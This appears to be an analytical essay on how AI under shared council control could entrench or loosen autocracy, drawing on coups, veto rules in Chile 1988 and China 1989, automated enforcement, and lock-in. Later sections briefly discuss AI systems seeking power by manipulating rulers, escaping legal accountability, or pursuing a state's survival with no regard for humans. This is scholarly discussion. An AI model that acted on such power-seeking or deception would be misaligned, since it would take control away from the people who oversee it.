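Whether an autocracy becomes a democracy seems to depend heavily on how the regime ends. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five autocracies that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invaders became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders. Transitions to democracy were also less common when the regime's end was violent. These are simple comparisons, and the countries where rulers negotiated may have had better prospects anyway.

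Researchers disagree about whether coups help democracy. Treisman cites studies suggesting that a violent coup can trigger a transition to democracy where economic development already favours one. The figures from Geddes and colleagues are less encouraging, although they combine coups with invasions and revolts. Both findings could be correct, because a coup might make democracy more likely in a fairly rich country even if most coups install another autocrat.

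Shared-control AI would be best at preventing coups, so the transitions it blocked might be the ones that have least often led to democracy. Suppose 200 autocracies fall, 100 by force and 100 in other ways, and 20 of the first group and 75 of the second become democracies. An AI that prevented every forced failure and changed nothing else would reduce the number of new democracies from 95 to 75. It would also prevent 80 changes from one autocracy to another, some of which would have brought citizens a better ruler and others a worse one.

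The assumption that nothing else would change is doubtful, because insiders often agree to an election out of fear that somebody will otherwise remove them by force. Without that fear, many of the 75 peaceful transitions might not have happened either.

Geddes and colleagues found that military regimes are the only major type of autocracy more likely to give way to democracy than to another autocracy. Officers in these regimes gave up power partly because they feared that the army would split, and AI under shared control would remove that fear.

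### Ruling parties that conceded from strength

Some rulers seem to have opened their regimes without a damaging split. In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that ruling parties in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia accepted democracy because they expected to do well under it. They point out that a party can compete in free elections without losing power. In a 2012 essay for The American Prospect, they wrote that these parties had enough power to resist democracy if they had wanted to.

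Slater and Wong think a party is most likely to concede in this way when it has built up considerable strength, such as a good economic record and a wide organization, then suffers a setback that shows its best days are over, and looks for a new source of legitimacy to stop the decline. A party that waits too long may no longer have the strength to compete.

Taiwan is the best example. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang, lifted martial law in 1987 and later allowed fully competitive elections. It remains one of the island's two main parties. But Inside Story lists several pressures on the party at the time: the Cold War was ending, civic groups wanted reform, and an opposition built on Taiwanese nationalism was gaining support.

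Treisman instead counts Taiwan's President Lee Teng-hui among the secret reformers whom insiders chose by mistake, and notes that angry veterans expelled him from the party after his term ended. Both accounts may be partly right, because the Kuomintang lifted martial law before Lee became president in 1988, and he then took reform further than many of his colleagues wanted.

Treisman lists South Korea's transition of 1987–88 as a probable case of elites making concessions to protesters to prevent a revolution. The ruling party's candidate won the presidential election that followed, but only after huge demonstrations and against a divided opposition. In Indonesia, President Suharto had already fallen when his successor, B. J. Habibie, introduced reforms that hurt the old ruling party.

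These cases show that a ruling party can choose democracy before it collapses, but they are weaker evidence that a party will do so without pressure. In 2013 Slater and Wong named Singapore, Malaysia and China as countries where ruling parties were well placed to concede but had not. Their later book, *From Development to Democracy* (2022), treats strength as necessary for this path but not sufficient. The Munk School at the University of Toronto says the book's central factor is rulers' confidence in victory and stability.

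Shared-control AI could make a ruling party more confident that reform would be stable, because reform would be less likely to set off a coup. But it would do little to make the party more confident of winning elections, and it would make the setbacks that prompt a strong party to reform less threatening. If a council sharing control of such AI had governed Taiwan, the Kuomintang's opponents could still have become more popular, but this would have mattered less to a council that felt sure of keeping power without them.

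### A safe way out of office

Rulers also need to know what will happen to them after they leave office. In data from Geddes and colleagues, 69% of leaders under personal rule suffered exile, prison or death immediately after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes.

A ruler whose regime falls is safer if democracy follows. When party regimes fell, 80% of their leaders avoided all three fates if the country became a democracy, but only 36% did if another autocracy took over. The figures were 63% and 37% for military regimes, and 36% and 16% for personal rule. A new autocrat has good reason to get rid of a former one who might return.

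Some rulers have a selfish reason to democratize. A general who expects rivals to overthrow him may prefer losing an election to being executed. AI under shared control would weaken that motive, because his rivals could not use the AI against him.

Even democracy offers the old rulers no certainty, since an opposition that promises to leave them alone may change its mind once in power. Politicians who took no part in the negotiations have even less reason to keep the promise. This is the same commitment problem, now between old rulers and new ones, and it can lead a dictator to fight to the end when a safe retirement would have been better for everyone.

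*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) found that some rulers have protected themselves by writing the next government's constitution. In data from 1875 to 2004, former dictators were considerably less likely to face severe punishment in democracies that inherited a constitution from the old regime. The result held under a statistical method meant to separate the constitution's effect from other reasons a dictator might escape punishment.

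Chile's 1990 transition took place under Pinochet's constitution, which gave allies of the old regime seats in the Senate, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the armed forces choose their own commanders. South Africa's transitional constitution of 1993 guaranteed the outgoing National Party a place in government until 1999, gave minorities a veto over some local decisions and protected soldiers, police and officials from dismissal. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo) lists other such protections, including legal immunities and a requirement for large majorities to change the rules.

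Such protections can last because opponents struggle to assemble a majority against them, and because members of the old elite can take an obvious breach as the signal to resist together. Often the threat of a coup also helps enforce them. If machines replaced the army, former rulers would lose that threat and might instead ask for a rule that the AI must not arrest them without the approval of a court or of their own representatives. Such a rule could make leaving office safer than any written promise does, provided that the new government could not secretly change it.

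The guarantee would harm citizens. It could shield people who had ordered murders, or give a former ruling party a permanent veto over the police. Schmitter observes that recent democracies have threatened property and privilege much less than earlier ones did, which removed a major reason for elites to bring autocracy back. These newer democracies also changed the distribution of power less than many of their supporters had hoped.

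Albertus and Menaldo do not try to explain why a regime starts negotiating. Their evidence shows that guarantees make it safer for rulers to leave office, but it does not show that rulers who are secure in power will want to leave.

### Would secure rulers still concede?

The political scientist Michael Miller argues that democratization is most likely when it would shift power least, either because rulers are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards. Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) connects this to Slater and Wong's work. Shared-control AI would strengthen rulers without making them more popular, so they would lose more by conceding democracy.

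Suppose a ruling party values a year in office at 1, a year out of office at 0, and next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. If it refuses elections, it faces a yearly chance *f* of losing power permanently. If it allows them, it expects to govern a fraction *w* of the time. Allowing elections is better for the party if *w* is greater than 0.05 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *f*)).

With a 5% yearly chance of losing power, the party should accept elections if it expects to govern more than 51% of the time. If the AI cuts that chance to 1%, the party must expect to govern more than 84% of the time, which few parties can count on in free elections. With no risk of losing power, it would have to win every election to do as well as it would by refusing to hold them.

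A guarantee of safety out of office reduces how often the party needs to govern. Suppose it values a year in opposition at 0.5 because the AI protects its leaders from arrest by a vengeful government. At a 1% risk, it would then need to govern about 68% of the time. That is less than the 84% it needed without the guarantee, but still more than the 51% it needed with neither the guarantee nor the AI's protection in office.

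Rulers may have motives that the calculation leaves out. Some believe in democracy, want foreign trade and recognition, or would rather retire than govern an angry country. On a council of five, one member might also expect to win a free election while the other four don't. That member would need two more votes to hold one, and could no longer turn to a general for help.

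## What happens when the ruling body cannot agree

Members of a council that shares control of an AI can still disagree over policy, succession or how to treat opponents. But without troops of their own, they can only withhold or trade their votes or make the dispute public, so splits among the elite play out in the council instead of the military.

Whether a split council helps citizens depends largely on what the AI does during a deadlock. Suppose crowds fill the capital's main square and the council is divided over whether to clear it. The division protects the crowd if the AI needs the council's agreement to use force, but not if the AI is already clearing the square and needs the council's agreement to stop.

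### Fresh consent and standing orders

Suppose each of the five members is 80% likely to approve a crackdown, independently of the others. A single ruler with the same inclination would have an 80% chance of ordering it. The chance that a majority of the five approves is 94%, and the chance that all five approve is 33% (0.8⁵).

Majority rule makes this crackdown more likely than one-man rule does, because majority voting mostly strengthens whatever the typical member already wants. A lone ruler who is usually willing to use force still has a one in five chance of refusing, while three of the council's five members would have to refuse to block the crackdown. When each member is only 40% likely to approve, majority rule makes the crackdown less likely. One ruler then approves with probability 0.40, a majority with probability 0.32 and all five members with probability 0.01.

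These figures assume that the AI needs a new vote for each use of force. An AI under standing orders would carry on until the council told it to stop. If each member is 80% likely to support a crackdown and stopping it takes a majority, the probability that it stops is 0.06. The table gives the probability that the crackdown goes ahead or, under standing orders, continues.

| Rule | Each member 80% likely to support it | Each member 40% likely to support it |
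|---|---|---|
| One ruler decides | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fresh consent from a majority | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Fresh consent from all five | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Standing order that a majority can stop | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Standing order that only all five can stop | more than 0.99 | 0.92 |

When all five members vote and a simple majority decides, fresh consent and standing orders give the same result, because one side always has at least three votes. The results can differ when a member abstains or the rule requires more than a simple majority. If one member abstains, any change still takes three votes, and each of the other four is 40% likely to support the crackdown, the probability that it starts under fresh consent is 0.18. The probability that it continues under standing orders is 0.52. If all five vote and any change must be unanimous, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.92.

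A council cannot vote on every burglary, so routine policing would have to run on standing orders, and the AI would need some way to tell when an operation stops being routine. Clearing fifty people who are blocking a road, for example, could count as routine or as something that needs fresh consent. Waiting for consent can also hurt citizens. If a mob attacks a minority's homes while the council argues, the AI does nothing, and a member could hold out for a favour before agreeing to send help.

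An order that lapses unless the council renews it is a compromise between the two. If each weekly vote had an independent 94% chance of winning a majority, a crackdown would have about a 55% chance of surviving ten votes. The real figure would probably be higher, because members who voted for a crackdown last week have usually committed themselves to it. But each renewal vote gives members who have changed their minds an opportunity to say so.

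### When members don't decide independently

The low figures for unanimity depend heavily on the assumption that members decide independently. If all five always voted alike, the probability of starting a crackdown would be the same under every voting rule as under one ruler. If they voted as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, and each was 40% likely to approve, the probability of unanimous approval would be 0.21, about twenty times the figure in the table.

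Members of the ruling body may vote as a bloc because they share interests. Five people who all expect prison if the regime falls will tend to agree that a crowd is a threat. Members may also vote together out of fear. One who thinks the crackdown will pass anyway gains nothing by opposing it and may lose a seat, or worse, so a rumour about how the vote will go can help decide the result.

Vote-trading also makes members' decisions depend on one another. Supporters and opponents of the crackdown can both bargain for colleagues' votes, but the side with more jobs to hand out has the advantage, and that is often the chair's side.

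### What vetoes protect

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), developed the standard theory of how vetoes affect policy. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they can all accept, but adding one whose preferences lie between those of the existing players doesn't reduce that number.

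Suppose the council's five members would ideally use force at levels 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Under unanimity, any current level from 2 to 9 stays in place, because the mildest member vetoes every increase and the harshest vetoes every cut. This protects citizens if the level is 2, but if a crackdown has already raised it to 8, the veto blocks a cut that a majority could make. If all five members wanted a level between 7 and 9, unanimity would offer citizens little protection, because the members would agree to raise any level below 7.

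The deadlock rule therefore determines what counts as the status quo. If the police need fresh consent to act, they hold back until the ruling body agrees, but if they have standing orders, they keep doing whatever they are already doing.

A veto that can block repression can just as easily block reform. Under unanimity, a single hardliner could prevent the council from releasing prisoners, repealing an emergency law or calling an election. A council could avoid this by requiring many votes to start using force and few to stop. Changing who controls the AI would still need many votes, to guard against a takeover.

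### Chile in 1988

In September 1973, the commanders of Chile's army, navy and air force and the head of its national police, the Carabineros, took power as a junta. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Robert Barros disputes most accounts of what followed, which describe it as the personal rule of the army commander, Augusto Pinochet. His evidence includes verbatim transcripts of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him.

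In 1974 and 1975 the junta adopted rules that partly separated executive from legislative power and required its decisions to be unanimous. Pinochet became president but could not make laws without his colleagues. When he later tried to combine the two powers, the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The 1980 constitution ended that dispute by leaving the junta's organization as it was.

Requiring unanimity did not protect the victims when the junta's members agreed. Barros finds that before the constitution no institution could restrain a united junta, and the courts failed to protect people from the massive repression after the coup. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) cites a truth commission's finding that the military murdered close to 3,000 people.

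The constitution's temporary articles, which applied for the rest of military rule, divided emergency powers by severity. According to the text published by Chile's interior ministry, declaring a state of siege required the junta's unanimous agreement, but Pinochet could declare a state of emergency by himself. He could also declare that internal peace was in danger, which gave him powers for six months at a time to arrest people for up to five days, restrict meetings and expel activists from the country. Nothing in the article granting these powers required the junta's agreement to renew them.

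As president, Pinochet gave up the army's seat on the junta to another army general, whom he could replace at any time. He had not chosen the other three members this way, and each of them had a veto.

The constitution also set out how military rule could end. The four commanders, including Pinochet, were to propose one candidate for the next presidential term, and voters would accept or reject him in a plebiscite. If voters rejected him, Pinochet would stay for one more year, and ninety days before that year ended he had to call elections for president and Congress. After he lost, elections would follow unless somebody changed the rules, and he didn't have the agreement needed to change them.

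Pinochet was the candidate in the plebiscite of October 5, 1988. Treisman cites him as a ruler who overestimated his popularity and split his own elite by losing. Pinochet did not intend to accept defeat. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified American records, describe a plan to provoke disorder as a pretext for annulling the vote. According to a CIA informant, the plan failed on the evening of the vote when the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations.

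The most detailed American account of what came next is the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*. The government had cut the junta's members off from the official results, so they relied on figures from the opposition's campaign. Shortly after one in the morning they met Pinochet at the presidential palace. To narrow Pinochet's options, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters on his way in that the opposition appeared to have won.

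Pinochet was furious. He had a document ready for the others to sign, giving him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei told him he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros also refused, as did Humberto Gordon, the army general whom Pinochet could have replaced. The report doesn't record an answer from the navy commander, José Merino. The agency marked the report as not finally evaluated, and there are other versions of that night. The official result was 54.7% against Pinochet and 43% for him, and a civilian government took office in March 1990.

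The unanimity rule mattered because Pinochet wanted signatures and couldn't get them. Montes and Vial also include the limits in the temporary articles among the reasons for the return to civilian rule. But it is hard to say how much the rule would have achieved alone, because the men who refused him commanded an air force and a national police force, the United States had warned his officers against annulling the vote, and the opposition had its own count of the ballots.

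With shared-control AI, the refusals could have been enough even if nobody had troops, because an AI that needed every member's consent to occupy a city would have stayed out of Santiago. They would not have been enough if the AI had already been holding the capital under a standing order, or if the president had been able to order the occupation alone.

Vetoes in the same constitution obstructed later reform. In the original text, changing the chapters on the armed forces and the National Security Council required the president's consent and a two-thirds vote in both chambers, then another two-thirds vote in the next Congress. Nine of the 35 senators would be appointed, including four former commanders, and those nine needed only three elected colleagues to block a change. Negotiators softened some of these rules in 1989. Montes and Vial conclude that the protections for the military and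 its supporters slowed reform but did not stop it.

### China in 1989

Students began demonstrating in Beijing in April 1989, and by mid-May they had occupied Tiananmen Square and some were on hunger strike. On the five-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, General Secretary Zhao Ziyang wanted to calm the protests through dialogue, while Premier Li Peng wanted to suppress them.

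The committee's rules let a majority decide. On May 16 Zhao proposed withdrawing a newspaper editorial that had condemned the movement. In *Follow the party and prosper* (2022), his former secretary Bao Tong counts three members in favour and two against. Zhao's side could have passed the resolution but chose to keep talking as a precaution.

Zhao then asked to see Deng Xiaoping, who was 84 and had no seat on the committee but chaired the commission in charge of the army. In a televised conversation on the 16th, Zhao had told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the party had resolved to refer important issues to Deng. Fewsmith's *What Zhao Ziyang Tells Us about Elite Politics in the 1980s* finds no obvious case in Zhao's memoir of Deng giving in to other leaders.

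Zhao expected a private conversation on May 17, but found the whole committee at Deng's house. Deng wanted martial law. How the members divided depends on who tells the story:

- Su, in *Deadly Decision in Beijing*, draws on several participants' recollections and finds two members in favour, two against and a fifth who hesitated before joining the supporters, without a formal vote.
- The *Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of leaked documents, put the split at two against two with one abstention, as The Irish Times' *Chinese leaders sharply divided over Tiananmen* reported. Evans (2001), in *New Documents Reveal U.S. Perceptions of 1989 Chinese Political Crisis*, describes the same deadlock and says that party elders led by Deng resolved it.
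- Li Peng's diary, which the 8964 Museum summarizes, has three members agreeing, one expressing concern and only Zhao opposed.

Zhao said, in remarks quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2005), that Deng could have imposed martial law even if all five members had opposed it. He also said that his view had been in the majority before the meeting, and that Qiao Shi, who had opposed martial law, approved it in front of Deng. If so, one member's vote depended on who was in the room, which the assumption of independent decisions leaves out.

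Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, writes that most of the committee thought martial law a terrible idea, yet even Zhao, who refused to carry out Deng's decision, accepted it as legitimate. Torigian's explanation is that these men saw Deng as the party's core leader, and rejecting him would have meant rejecting the party to which they had given their lives.

The order met some resistance lower in the chain of command. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, said on May 18 that he was unwilling to take part. Fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind the next day, but his superiors had already decided to remove him, and his troops went to Beijing without him. On the night of June 3 the army fought its way into the city centre. Su says the army killed thousands of unarmed civilians, while the official figure, according to The Irish Times,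 was 218.

The division among the leaders may have made things worse for the protesters. Su argues that the leaders were using the protest to gain an advantage in a struggle over the succession. In such a struggle, a hardliner has a reason to favour a crackdown whether or not the crowd threatens the regime, because it ruins the rival who argued for dialogue. Shared control of AI would not remove that motive.

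However, an AI could have enforced the procedure. Some Chinese officers believed that a martial law order needed the signatures of Deng, Zhao and Yang Shangkun, a senior leader of the military commission. Soldiers who believed this could still be pressured into obeying, but an AI built to require all three signatures would have waited for Zhao's. An AI that required three votes from the Standing Committee would not have acted if the Tiananmen Papers are right about the split, but would have if Su is right.

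### Who breaks the tie

Chile and China differed in much more than their deadlock rules. Chile's commanders led separate services and had just watched their president lose a public vote, while China's leaders deferred to an elder whose authority predated their own. The comparison therefore can't measure how much a deadlock rule matters, but it shows where one can fail.

In China, one man made the decision when the ruling body disagreed. Many organizations let the chair break a deadlock, but on a council with an AI, that rule would undo shared control. If the council needs unanimity but the chair decides whenever members disagree, the crackdown goes ahead exactly when the chair wants it, with probability 0.80 or 0.40, the same as under one ruler. The chair also gains a reason to prevent agreement.

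Chile's constitution had a different fallback for choosing a president or a candidate. If the commanders failed to agree within 48 hours, the National Security Council decided by a majority of its members. Applying the same procedure to the use of force would replace unanimity with majority rule after a two-day delay. If each member is 80% likely to approve a crackdown, the probability of one would rise from 0.33 to 0.94. The delay might still save lives if tempers cool or a member uses the time to warn the public, as Matthei did on the palace steps.

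A voting rule also gives little protection if one man can choose who votes, as in Stalin's Politburo. Zhao submitted his resignation the day after the meeting at Deng's house, and Deng chose Jiang Zemin to succeed him. An AI that required the general secretary's signature could have accepted Jiang's as soon as it recognized him as general secretary. A dissenter's veto would be protected only if removing a member were at least as hard as ordering the crackdown that the member opposes. A replacement might also have to wait some weeks before voting on the use of force.

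A deadlock could also send the decision to voters. After the plebiscite, Chile's rules led to an election unless the junta agreed on something else, and a council could adopt a similar rule for any dispute it failed to resolve within, say, six months. The rule would push members to compromise, since most would rather concede to a colleague than face voters. But under unanimity, a member who expected to win a free election could force one by rejecting every compromise. The other four would expect this, so a closed council is unlikely to adopt such a rule unless its members badly need public support or cannot yet tell which of them voters would prefer.

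## What leverage citizens keep when enforcers are automated

Rulers have depended on soldiers, police and officials who came from the population and sometimes sided with it, and on ordinary people's work and taxes. Automation could reduce both kinds of dependence. This is the second reason to fear that shared-control AI would entrench an oligarchy, because a council that doesn't need the public has little incentive to make concessions to it.

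### When soldiers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, provides the best-known figures on protest and disobedient soldiers. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to end a regime or a foreign occupation, or to secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded.

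Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether security forces defected, meaning they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Security forces defected in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. In their statistical model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times higher where security forces defected.

The 46 is an odds ratio, and it exaggerates how much protesters depend on defections by security forces. If 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections, the other 48% succeeded without them. Since 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, successes without defections make up about a quarter of the total (0.48 × 0.53). A campaign without defections therefore had at least a one in four chance of success, so defections could have raised the chance about fourfold at most. Stephan and Chenoweth point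 out that in many of Europe's 1989 revolutions, civilians and officials changed sides when soldiers did not.

It is also unclear how much the defections affected the outcomes. The data describe each campaign in its peak year and do not show the order of events, and soldiers may desert a ruler because he is already losing. The data also omit most movements that the police crushed at the start.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful protest to make soldiers more likely to defect, but found no statistically significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think earlier studies combined different kinds of disloyalty. They found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, to speak up for the opposition or against the regime, and to withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides are more likely during violent campaigns.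 For an unarmed crowd, shirking may be enough, since police who arrive late or aim high can save lives without joining a revolution, but a drone that works as intended would not shirk.

Researchers now disagree about whether nonviolent campaigns do substantially better than violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), the book that grew out of the article. They found misreported results and estimates that shifted under modest changes to the models, and concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns do substantially better. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. In an August working paper listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, they call the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong".

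This dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns work better than violent ones, and citizens can gain from disobedient soldiers whichever side is right. But the 2008 defection figures come from the same research project, so some caution is warranted. Treisman's histories provide separate support, because rulers had alienated their army or security services in about a quarter of the democratizations he studied.

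Protest was becoming less effective well before anyone automated the police. Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed.

Some human forces already obey about as reliably as a machine would. Alexander Lukashenko filled Belarus's security services with loyalists, including his eldest son, and they showed no sign of wavering during the protests of 2020 and 2021, when at least 30,000 people were arrested. Where only some units desert, Chin and colleagues expect stalemate or civil war, as in Syria and Libya after 2011, more often than a peaceful transition. Citizens of such countries would lose less leverage to automated police than citizens whose soldiers might refuse orders together.

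### How few machines it might take

A government could escape the risk of police refusing orders without automating its whole force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler needs eight of his ten police units to clear the capital, and that each unit independently has a 90% chance of obeying. He then has a 93% chance of getting at least eight. If a large peaceful protest lowers each unit's chance of obeying to 70%, his chance falls to 38%, even though most units would still obey. Replacing some of the units with machines that always obey would raise his chance again.

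| Machine units out of ten | Chance that at least eight units obey |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 8 | 100% |

With six machine units, he is almost as safe as he was before the protest.

Human police officers watch each other, so refusals to obey orders tend to spread. Machines could stop refusals from spreading. An officer who sees drones already clearing the square may decide that he would lose his job by refusing, without saving anyone.

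The calculation overstates the ruler's power if the machines still need human pilots and technicians, who can refuse. A technicians' strike could ground a whole fleet, while a police unit that disobeys removes only itself.

But technicians may be less likely to refuse than riot police. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that security forces defect partly because they consider the political and personal consequences of using violence on unarmed people. A technician who charges batteries at a depot 50 kilometres away never faces the crowd. A government could also vet a few hundred technicians far more thoroughly than a hundred thousand soldiers.

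### Workers and taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments cannot function without them. The second reason also applies to dictatorships. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had an incentive to build schools and extend political rights. Most of what a state does, including collecting taxes, also depends on people complying without being forced.

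AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens in two ways. If AI does most of the work, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits and have less reason to keep the population skilled and productive. If it also staffs the security forces, rulers no longer have to worry about angering soldiers or their families. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough surveillance might break up unrest before it could put pressure on the government.

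No one has to plan this. Governments would automate enforcement to keep up with rival states and to save money. They would also do it because AI systems, if they stay under control, don't build power bases of their own or defy orders out of conviction, which would especially appeal to rulers who distrust each other.

States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income is more like rent from property than taxes on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, on the same comparison. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in investing in people,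 as some oil-rich governments have.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Those states still need soldiers, and they hand out jobs and subsidies partly because their people might revolt. A government with automated forces would not need soldiers or fear revolt, so whatever it gave its citizens would depend on its goodwill.

Oil does not affect every country the same way, however. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remains one. Among dictatorships, Boix and Svolik found that dependence on oil made no significant difference to whether a ruler created a legislature. If AI income works like oil income, much may depend on which institutions a country has when the money starts to arrive, because voters who already choose the ruling body could insist on a share, while people under a closed council would have no way to do so.

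The two kinds of leverage may also disappear at different times. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US GDP goes to workers, a share that has barely changed in a century. Strikes will do damage as long as that lasts. Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue a year, 80 of it from people's work, and a general strike stops half of that work for three months. The strike costs the government 10. Once only 10 of the 100 comes from people's work, the same strike costs it 1.25.

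A government could probably buy a robot police force sooner than it could automate an entire economy, so for some years a strike might achieve more than a mass protest in the capital. Automated police could arrest the strike's leaders, but they could not easily make engineers run a power station well.

### What facial recognition has done to protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed measurements of AI's effect on unrest. It matches records of local unrest in China with 28,023 contracts that police and other public security agencies awarded to facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

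Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because the places that expect unrest buy the most. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using variation in the weather, which affects whether people gather but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect those prefectures being richer or more modern.

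Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their staff did skilled desk work. Cameras had therefore begun to replace some of the officers who might one day refuse an order. The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after winning its first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have.

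Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. They studied software that helps human police, so its effect on unrest is weak evidence about machines that use force.

Cameras may deter protesters by removing the safety of a large crowd. If police can arrest 500 people in a day, a marcher's risk of arrest is 5% in a crowd of 10,000 and 0.5% in a crowd of 100,000. If cameras can identify four in five marchers and the government can later cancel their travel permits automatically, a marcher's risk of losing a permit is 80% whatever the size of the crowd.

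Democracies use such systems too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six of them in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. One such feature was that operators often ignored the rules on human oversight, which made the oversight meaningless.

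The comparison relies on public documents and does not measure effects on protest, but it points to a weakness in shared control. A council's vote is also a form of human oversight, and members who receive a list of 4,000 suspects every Monday may soon approve it without reading it.

### Could AI help the other side?

AI could also help people organize. A small movement could use it to translate appeals, check rumours, plan marches and find lawyers for those arrested. Erica Chenoweth, who leads the Nonviolent Action Lab, says movements need a new playbook, and the lab has a project on AI and democracy movements.

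The most useful tool might be one that tells people how many others will join a protest. Nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent protest campaign, and Chin and colleagues think people stay home partly because they expect everyone else to. An app could let people promise to march only if 100,000 others promise too. This would work only if the government could not read the list of names, add fake ones or shut down the app. If the march went ahead, the protesters would still face automated enforcers.

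Another hope is that autocrats will lose control of their own AI systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictatorships are especially vulnerable to this, because an AI seeking power in one would have to manipulate only a single suspicious leader. If he is right, a council would be safer for its members than one-man rule, since the AI would have to deceive several people who could check its claims with each other.

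The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks that no type of government is safe from autonomous AI systems. Law controls people by holding them responsible and threatening them with sanctions, and neither works on these systems. Veitch therefore calls their power "a-legal", meaning that the categories of legal and illegal do not fit it. Governments that build such systems into their basic functions come to depend on something they cannot hold to account, and he considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democracies. His argument concerns legal concepts and does not establish how likely any particular government is to lose control. A council could also restrain its machines by technical rather than legal means.

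Even if the rulers lost control, citizens would not gain it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that keeps pursuing its own survival with little regard for any human, including its rulers. Fear of such a failure could help citizens earlier on, because a council that doubts its AI has a selfish reason to keep some human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

### What sharing control adds

Citizens would lose all this leverage just as surely if one ruler controlled the machines, so the loss is a much stronger argument against automating repression than against sharing control of the machines. People who can still prevent their police from being automated have good reason to do so, whoever would be in command.

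If citizens can't prevent the automation of enforcers, their leverage depends on whom they can still influence. Protesters used to need the sympathy of thousands of soldiers. With automated enforcers, they would need to win over a single ruler, or three members of a five-member council that decides by majority vote. The council gives them more people to approach and a better chance that someone inside will argue their case. For example, a port strike might cost one member a fortune and turn him against a crackdown that his colleagues want.

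But council members have more to lose than soldiers do. A conscript who lets a crowd through may have a brother in it, and he can go home when the regime falls, whereas a council member may go to prison. A council member who sided with the protesters anyway would bring them a vote but no troops.

### Rule without an end date

Sharing control of AI could make citizens' loss of leverage last longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, presents the extreme version of this worry. It argues that AI able to do practically all the work people do could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years or more.

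Human institutions change because their founders die and later generations reinterpret or forget what the founders wanted. Digital systems can store goals exactly, correct copying errors and keep backups in many places. An institution built on such systems could resolve ambiguous rules by consulting an AI that still had the founders' aims, and it could check each new generation of AI against the previous one. If it also had unchallenged economic and military power, no outsider could end it.

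This is far from anything in the historical record. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a yearly risk of failure of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the 2% that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to stay below one in a million. A council that governs one country among many could not get its risk nearly that low while foreign armies could still invade, so the argument applies mainly to a government, or an alliance of governments, with no serious rivals left.

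Even a few centuries under such a regime would be a very long time for its citizens, and a regime would need much less than world domination to last that long. A regime with a 0.2% yearly risk of failure has an even chance of surviving for almost 350 years.

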